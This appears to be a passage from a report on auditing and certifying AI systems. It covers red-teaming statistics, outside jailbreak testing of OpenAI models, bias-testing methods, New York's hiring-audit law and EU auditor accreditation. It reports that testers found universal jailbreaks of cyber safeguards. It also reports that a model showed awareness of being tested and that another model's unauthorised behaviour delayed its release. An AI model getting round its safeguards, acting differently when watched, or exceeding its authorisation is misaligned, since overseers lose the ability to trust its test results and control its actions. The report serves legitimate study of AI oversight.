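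Published results often omit what a reader needs for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced a harmful one. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

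### Why attacks are not a sample of ordinary use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. If the red team invents 3,000 typing errors at a desk, the bound covers errors that people invent at desks, and nurses on a night shift may make different ones. According to Kaur, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without some assumption that links the test inputs to real use.

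Red-teaming can overstate or understate how often a system will fail in use. Red-teamers choose difficult inputs, so a system usually fails more often with them than with ordinary users, and OpenAI warns that scores on its hostile prompts do not represent real traffic. But real users can also do harmful things that no tester thought of. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. Some of this gap is to be expected, since hostile prompts ought to differ from ordinary ones. A comparison with real attacks would be more informative, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

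A tester needs a sample of ordinary use to estimate how often a system will fail in it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results automatically. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's actual record. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer kinds of failure.

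A developer can put a statistical bound on the error rate found by replaying old conversations through a new model. However, those conversations include few of the people who will start using the model only because it is good enough to help them. An auditor of a hospital triage system would therefore need to replay old records to estimate the everyday error rate, and use red-teaming to look for failures that the records don't contain.

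Adaptive attacks make trials even harder to count. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting each prompt separately would overstate the evidence a hundredfold. A second trial would need a different tester who starts from scratch.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a team's method finds a serious failure in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If the auditor initially thinks a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and the team finds no serious failure, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If the method instead found serious failures in 85 per cent of acceptably safe systems, the probability would fall only to 40 per cent.

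These rates are hypothetical. To estimate the first, an auditor has to try the method on a system it knows is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The triage auditor could have the company plant a serious fault in a copy of the tool. If the red team misses it, the team's finding nothing wrong with the real tool is only weak evidence that the tool is safe.

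### What outside testers found in 2026

AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times, but then gave AISI a wrongly configured version, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reports that the final version blocked all the verified, severe cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. That is some reassurance, but under a certification regime the auditor would have had to test the corrected version before anyone could use it.

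GPT-5.6 had more testing and a similar outcome. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

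In both cases the findings improved the safeguards but did not stop the release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. It is unclear whether any red-team result prompted that request.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI again hired four private organisations, which found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI credits new training for the improvement, and it may well be right. But its own staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks. The outside result is therefore evidence of what those four teams could do with the access they had, and a different team might have done better.

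Later that month OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. So even without a law, a company can hold back a release because of a test result, if it chooses to act on it.

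Companies also choose whether outsiders test their models at all. NIST says the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with AI developers to evaluate models before and after release. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration's framework for such tests, which officials had finalised in August, was voluntary and still unpublished. In the same month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

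### What a test cannot cover

Even good testers have limited time. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so testers who stopped after four might have concluded that the safeguards were sound. Criminals can keep trying as long as people use the model, and they can share whatever works.

The developer may also change the system after the test. A new filter or a reworded instruction can fix one weakness and create another, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on.

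Attackers will invent new methods after the certificate is issued. Testers can prepare for this a little by holding back some types of attack during development, then checking whether the system resists them as well as it resists familiar ones. Kaur wants developers to report the difference. A large difference would suggest that the system has learned to recognise particular phrasings rather than to avoid the harm.

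Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 indicated some awareness of being tested in about 22 per cent of samples in trials by the evaluation company Apollo Research.

### Whether red-teaming can have a pass mark

Testers and researchers disagree about whether a certificate should depend on passing a red-team test, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects some of their conflicting views. One group of researchers, drawing on a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, concluded that the method can't effectively assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society. Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests later. On this view, a red team finds faults for engineers to fix, but finding none doesn't measure how safe the system is.

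Kaur argues that a pass mark can be calculated for some failures. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test without a failure then has to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means failing 1 per cent of the time and "safe" means failing half as often, 915 trials without a failure are enough. If both failure rates are a hundred times lower, 92,097 such trials are needed.

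At some point beyond that, no affordable test will be enough. Kaur says the developer should then admit that clean results can't certify the system against that kind of harm, and rely on other evidence. Kaur's approach is useful because it shows that tests can do more than reveal faults. If the worry is a failure rate of 1 per cent, a tester who tries 520 prompts should expect about five failures, so finding none is strong evidence that the rate is lower. But Kaur's pass marks assume independent trials that resemble real use, and a skilled attacker doesn't provide those.

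Refusing a certificate for any serious failure would be too strict for frontier AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system AISI tested, so such a rule would have blocked them all. But the effort needed to find them varied, with a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. A regulator could therefore base the pass mark on effort, for instance by requiring that a team with specified skills and access finds no universal jailbreak in 200 hours. GPT-5.5, as AISI first tested it, would have failed that test clearly.

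Setting the number of hours would still require a judgement about which attackers matter and how much harm they could do. An effort-based pass mark also depends heavily on the testers' skill. A developer could pass more easily by choosing a mediocre team, so the auditor should choose the team and check its skill on a system with known faults.

A pass mark is easier to defend for the triage tool, which accepts only a few kinds of entry and whose errors a nurse or doctor can recognise. Its auditor could reasonably refuse a certificate if one realistic entry made the tool miss a dying patient, and require a repair and a new test. If two weeks of attacks found no failures, the certificate should give the team's size, access and hours. The estimate of how often the tool fails should come from the trial on real patients.

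## How bias testing works

Bias testing uses ordinary cases to compare groups of people, whereas red-teaming looks for the worst failures, whoever the patient is. If the triage tool misses 14 per cent of urgent cases in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 5 per cent among everyone else, its overall miss rate is only 5.9 per cent.

The auditor has to choose the groups, the outcome and the harm to examine, and find out who belongs to which group. It then calculates the differences between the groups and their uncertainty, looks for causes, and decides whether the differences are acceptable.

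### Choosing the groups, the outcome and the harm

The triage company's safety case covers sex, age and ethnic group. An auditor might add patients who don't speak the local language, because the tool reads notes that a nurse types after talking to them. Combinations matter too, since the tool could work well for women and for old people but badly for old women. But each extra division leaves fewer patients in each group, so an auditor can't examine every combination.

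The outcome to measure depends on the harm. A hiring tool harms people by denying them a chance at a job, so the auditor counts who gets through. A triage tool harms people mainly by leaving them to wait while they are dangerously ill, so the auditor counts the urgent patients it misses. Four measures cover most cases:

| Measure | Calculation for one group | In the triage tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
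| Selection rate | People the system selects, divided by people it assesses | Share of the group that the tool ranks as urgent |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate, divided by the highest selection rate of any group | How the group's share compares with the highest share |
| False negative rate | Positive cases the system misses, divided by all positive cases | Share of urgent patients whom the tool ranks as non-urgent |
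| False positive rate | Negative cases the system selects, divided by all negative cases | Share of non-urgent patients whom the tool ranks as urgent |

Suppose a hiring tool sends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women through to an interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. US enforcement agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 is therefore a reason to investigate the tool but does not prove that it discriminates unlawfully.

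### Finding out who belongs to which group

Hospitals failed to record ethnicity for many patients in the triage trial, and data-protection law makes the gap harder to fill. EU law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. Age and sex are not on that list, so the company can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

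The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The developer must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health, infringe fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system does not learn from data, these rules cover only its test data. Article 10 does not limit how much a system's results may differ between groups.

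The Act especially emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if the triage tool ranks some sick patients too low, a few will give up and go home, and the hospital's records may then list them as not needing treatment. If the company retrains the tool on those records, the tool will probably rank similar patients even lower.

The original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amending regulation replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. In the preamble, the European Union explains that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk class can also cause discrimination, for instance by scoring applications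 for permits. A hospital could now rely on Article 4a to check how the triage tool treats its own patients. Developers can also use it to prepare before their high-risk duties begin.

The permission is exceptional, and all of these conditions apply:

- The use of the data is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
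- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop the company from showing its outside auditor which patients belong to which ethnic group, although the Act elsewhere gives notified bodies access to test data. The auditor could work around this by writing the analysis, watching the company run it, and taking away only the totals. The deletion rule causes a similar problem, because the company may have lawfully destroyed the data behind its claim by the time the auditor returns a year later.

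Article 4a also does not require the organisations it newly covers to test for bias. A hospital that prefers not to know how the tool treats different ethnic groups may skip the test unless another law requires it.

### How certain a gap is

Suppose the triage trial includes 400 urgent men and 400 urgent women. The tool misses 20 of the men (5 per cent) and 32 of the women (8 per cent). "Urgent" here means everyone who should see a doctor quickly, a much larger group than the critically ill patients in the company's accuracy claim.

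To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies from one sample to another. For two groups of size *n* with a combined miss rate *p*, the standard error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here *p* is 52/800, or 0.065, so the standard error is about 0.0174. The result of the division, called *z*, is 0.03/0.0174, or about 1.7. This is below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require, a value that chance would reach only 5 per cent of the time if the true rates were equal.

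With 1,600 urgent patients in each group and the same miss rates, the standard error halves and *z* rises to about 3.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

In the smaller trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points, so the tool could be missing far more women than men. If an auditor accepted every gap that was not statistically significant, a company would improve its chances of passing by running a small trial. It makes more sense to require the company to show that the gap is below a stated limit. To rule out a gap of 2 percentage points, the company would need just over 900 urgent patients in each group, even if the tool missed exactly 5 per cent of each group.

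Small groups may never reach that number. If the trial includes 60 urgent patients from one ethnic minority and the tool misses none of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5 per cent under the rule of three. The auditor can pool several trials, require extra recruitment, or record that the evidence for this group is weak, but should not treat the lack of evidence as a pass.

Testing many groups increases the risk of finding a gap by chance. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" gap (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor should therefore name the main comparisons in advance and treat unexpected gaps in other comparisons as reasons for another test.

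The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If the hiring tool selected 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the impact ratio would be 0.75, which fails the rule, but *z* would be only about 1. The rule also works poorly when errors are rare. The triage tool catches 95 per cent of urgent men and 92 per cent of urgent women, so it easily passes with a ratio of 0.97. But it misses 5 per cent of urgent men and 8 per cent of urgent women, so an urgent woman is 60 per cent more likely to be overlooked.

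### Why a system cannot be equal on every measure

Staff who use the triage tool also care about its positive predictive value, the share of patients ranked as urgent who really are urgent. If the share of patients who are urgent (the base rate) differs between two groups, a tool with equal error rates for both will have unequal predictive values. The table shows 100 older and 100 younger patients.

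| | Older patients | Younger patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patients | 50 | 20 |
| Urgent patients the tool catches | 45 | 18 |
| Urgent patients it misses | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 5 | 8 |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but an "urgent" ranking is less likely to be correct for a younger patient. Suppose the company adjusts the tool so that it still catches 18 urgent younger patients but raises only 2 false alarms. The predictive value is then 90 per cent for both groups, but the false positive rate falls to 2 of 80, or 2.5 per cent, for younger patients and remains 10 per cent for older ones.

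The three rates are tied together by arithmetic. If *b* is the base rate, *v* the positive predictive value and *m* the false negative rate, then the false positive rate equals

*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. Even a tool with no false alarms would give equally reliable "non-urgent" rankings in both groups only if it also missed no urgent cases.

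Equal selection rates would be even worse in this example. The tool in the table ranks 50 older and 26 younger patients as urgent, an impact ratio of 0.52. To reach 50 in both groups, it would have to rank at least 30 non-urgent younger patients as urgent, and seriously ill patients would wait behind them.

A developer can nearly always find some measure on which its system looks fair, so the auditor's criterion has to state which measures count. For the triage tool, a regulator might set a maximum miss rate for every group and a maximum gap of 2 percentage points between groups. Without the maximum miss rate, a company could close the gap by making the tool worse for men. In hiring, nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so error rates are usually unavailable and auditors compare selection rates instead.

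### From a gap to its cause

The best fix depends on the cause. The triage tool may miss more women because its training data included too few women with heart attacks. Nurses may describe the same symptoms differently in men and women. Or the women in the trial may have been more likely than the men to come from a hospital that enters its data carelessly, in which case the tool would do equally badly with that hospital's men.

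The auditor can compare miss rates within each hospital and each type of complaint to see whether the gap persists. It can also change only the patient's sex in old records and run them through the tool again. If the rankings change, the tool is using sex directly. If they don't, the tool may still be reacting to wording in the notes that differs between men and women, so this test can't rule out bias.

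A biased definition of "urgent" is harder to detect. If the trial counts patients as urgent only when doctors treated them quickly, and doctors were slow to recognise heart attacks in women, some of the women the tool missed will not count as urgent, and the measured gap between women and men will be too small. Later deaths and readmissions are a better standard because they depend less on the first doctor's judgement.

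The auditor applies the criterion once it understands the cause. A regulator that writes the criterion should know how nurses perform without the tool. If nurses fail to recognise women who need urgent care more often than the tool does, refusing the certificate would leave women worse off. But beating the nurses' current average is a low standard, because the tool would repeat the same mistake in two hundred departments, while a nurse's mistakes affect only one.

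### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require them for commercial systems. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool.

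For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead if an employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, because two groups may have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5 per cent. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

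The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, searching for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These results don't show how many of the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it, or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up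 survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were probably better than is typical. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have feared lawsuits, since a bad result could help someone sue them for far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

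Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. An audit usually contains many ratios, so most individual ratios could still have been above 0.8. Missing data was the more serious problem, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Missing demographic data can change an impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 36 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36/150, or 24 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios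 could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

The law allows audits to use test data when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the result gave no information about how the tool treats people.

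The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between combined impact ratios and those for each position. Combining jobs can even reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
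| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Management | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 195 of 400 (49%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 1.39 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, but the tool appears to favour them when the figures are combined, because most women applied for the job that was easier to get.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the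 city's hotline never reached the department. Few applicants would know to complain, since they rarely learn how software ranked them.

Local Law 144 remains in force, and the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells the audits the law requires and would benefit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) gives some independent support for their view, describing a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

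Other states have not copied the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect since January 2026. Connecticut will require employers to tell people about AI tools used in employment decisions from October 2027, and will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a stronger reason to test properly than New York's law, which mainly encourages them to publish something. A certification regime could go further by sending every result to the regulator and refusing a certificate when the data is missing.

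### Testing general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model writes text in answer to almost any request, so it has no single selection rate as a hiring tool does, and many of its answers can't be marked right or wrong. It may also infer a person's group from a name or dialect. Auditors therefore often write several versions of a request that differ only in the person described, and compare the answers. They need to run each version more than once because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

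Omar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version had no personal description, and the other 31 assigned the patient to different social groups. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income.

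Because the clinical details were identical, the labels must have caused the differences. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of real men and women, whose illnesses also differ. But the test measures how explicit labels change models' outputs, while nurses' notes more often only hint at this information. It also cannot show how many real patients would be harmed, and developers have since replaced the models tested. If the triage company built its next version on a language model, the auditor would need to run such a test on that exact version, using the company's own instructions and typical nurses' notes, and also measure missed cases among real patients.

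## How auditors are accredited and kept independent

New York City's hiring law requires bias auditors to be independent, but nobody has to check whether they know how to test software. A hospital that buys the triage tool is also little better at judging the auditor's work than the company's. European product law deals with this by having other bodies check the auditor.

### Who checks the auditor

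The checks form a chain:

1. ISO and IEC publish standards for how a competent and impartial auditor works.
2. A national accreditation body assesses the auditor against one of these standards and returns regularly to see whether it still complies.
3. A national authority designates the auditor as a notified body, which gives its certificates legal effect.
4. Accreditation bodies from other countries review the national accreditation body, so that each country can accept the others' accreditations.

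A 2008 EU regulation allows each member state only one accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the auditors it assesses. If there were several, an auditor could look for the most lenient. In the Netherlands, the accreditation body is the Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA). The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes the RvA in *Accreditation Council* as an independent private foundation that checks every year whether auditors are competent, consistent and impartial. The EU began revising the 2008 regulation in 2025, and the RvA expected the work to continue into 2026 (*Our valuable relationships*).

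European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the accreditation bodies' association, organises the peer reviews. EA (2025) counted 47 members, 44 of which had signed its agreement to recognise one another's accreditations. The reviewers understand the work, but they may be gentler than outsiders because they are reviewing colleagues and will be reviewed in turn. Nobody above the auditor routinely retests the triage tool, so if the auditor overlooked the patients who left the hospital early, the accreditation body would notice only if it happened to examine that audit closely.

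The state itself would probably assess the notified body that audits the triage tool, because EU medical-device law does not use accreditation to show that these bodies are competent. In the Netherlands, the health minister designates them, and the health inspectorate, IGJ, says they are reassessed every five years.

A notified body for medical devices also needs designation under the AI Act to assess the AI in them, but the 2026 amendments make this designation easier to get. Where a product law has its own designation procedure, an auditor can apply for both designations at once. Existing notified bodies may also assess high-risk AI in their products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That allowance ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to most AI in regulated products, so it mainly helps companies that want an early assessment.

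### What the standards for auditors test

Each kind of assessment has its own standard.

| Standard | Type of auditor | What the accreditation body looks for | Example for the triage tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier of products, processes or services | Ability to judge a product against requirements, with a final decision by someone who did not evaluate it | Deciding whether this version of the tool meets the requirements |
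| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier of management systems | Ability to audit a company's procedures and keep checking them | Reviewing how the company handles patients missing from its trial data |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Valid methods, suitable equipment and reliable results | Measuring how often the tool misses urgent patients |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifier of AI management systems | Everything in 17021-1, plus knowledge of AI and enough time for the audit | Reviewing how the company manages all its AI work |

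ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Around December 2023, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, three companies told the Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) that they were interested in accreditation for this work, according to RvA's *Our customer awareness*. A 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes, so it would not show a hospital how well a triage tool ranks patients.

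European accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment. In a report on the choice of standards, EA (2026) explains that the notified body must assess the technical documentation of a particular AI system as well as audit the quality management system, which makes the procedure product certification. EA wants one standard for each procedure because auditors in different countries would otherwise have to meet different requirements, which makes accreditations hard to compare and gives some auditors an unfair cost advantage.

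A supplementary rule from EA (2026), published in June, requires ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation for Annex VII and gives accreditation bodies a year to implement it. A laboratory accredited only under ISO/IEC 17025 does not qualify. Jacobs and colleagues point out that EA's preferences do not bind governments, and a national authority can still publish a different choice.

The rule also lists clauses from other standards that accreditation bodies must check. For Annex VII, these cover the auditor's ability to reach a decision from evidence and to approve a quality management system. For the examination of product types under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the list adds product knowledge and testing. It is odd that the list for AI omits both, since Annex VII lets a notified body run its own tests. Auditors who test products must still meet the relevant parts of 17025, because 17065 requires it,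 but an accreditation body that works from the list could easily give the quality of AI tests too little attention.

### What DEKRA's accreditation allows

DEKRA, a testing and certification company, announced in March 2026 that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric AI under the AI Act (DEKRA, 2026). Its accreditation, from the Dutch Accreditation Council, covers remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but not hiring software or the triage tool.

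Even with accreditation, DEKRA can become a notified body only if the state designates it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an auditor applies to a national authority, which notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the auditor is accredited and two months if it is not. The notification must specify the assessment activities and the types of AI system, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024). The Commission then gives the notified body a number and publishes a list with its name and permitted activities, according to the Commission's *Article 35* page.

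Accreditation is easy to confuse with notified-body status. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called DEKRA "officially authorized", and DEKRA used similar language. In *EU AI Act Accreditation*, its service page as of July 2026, DEKRA promises an EU certificate to systems that pass, but still refers only to accreditation. DEKRA's list of Dutch accreditations shows notified-body status for medical devices and rail, but not for the AI Act.

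The maker of an emotion-recognition system should therefore look for DEKRA's AI Act entry in the Commission's list before relying on a DEKRA certificate to enter the market. It has until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start. It should also read the exact scope of the accreditation, because DEKRA holds separate Dutch accreditations for certifying products, auditing management systems, testing and inspection. RvA's *ASR110 Accreditation of certification bodies for products processes and services* (2025) requires a product certifier's scope of accreditation to name the certification scheme.

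DEKRA offers AI Act training as well as testing and certification. A general course on the law does not threaten its independence, but if its trainers told a developer how to fix a particular system and their colleagues then certified it, DEKRA would be judging its own advice. Article 31 of the Act prohibits notified bodies from providing consultancy that could compromise their independence, and an accreditation body should check how a company separates training from such consultancy.

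### When the developer chooses and pays

A developer can choose and pay its auditor even if that auditor is accredited or designated. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

Suppose the triage company's future business is worth €400,000 in profit to its auditor, and the auditor realises that the tool should fail. If the auditor approves the tool and somebody finds out, it will lose €5 million in damages and lost business from other clients. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is €250,000, so an auditor that cared only about money would approve the tool.

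Most auditors also care about patients and their professional reputation, but even honest auditors make mistakes that a developer can exploit. If each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad tool, independently of the others, a developer that can try five has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval. Annex VII makes this harder through the developer's written declaration and the exchange of information about refusals. The developer can still ask around before it applies and pick the auditor that seems most lenient.

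An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer if it needs permission to see the next model, because it then has a reason to avoid annoying the developer during the current audit.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the environmental regulator required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure and report their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports their two-year test of a different arrangement.

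They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking.
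- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

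Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. They evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly, so more training would not have solved the problem. This matters for AI because accreditation mainly tests whether auditors have the competence and procedures to do good work, and is less suited to checking whether they use them when the truth would upset a client.

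The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, since the researchers introduced most of them together. A legislator who copied only the central fund might get much less improvement. AI audits can also be harder to back-check. A second engineer can climb the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and a second auditor can rerun the triage tool on the same patient records. But if an auditor concludes that a frontier model is unlikely to have hidden aims, another expert may disagree even if both are honest.

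### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received them. The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

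TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. The auditors did not test the implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, a German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed the patient's claim.

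French courts were harsher on TÜV Rheinland. After years of conflicting judgments, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the company had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women. By then more than a decade had passed since the discovery, so the threat of liability had done little for the patients and had probably confused auditors.

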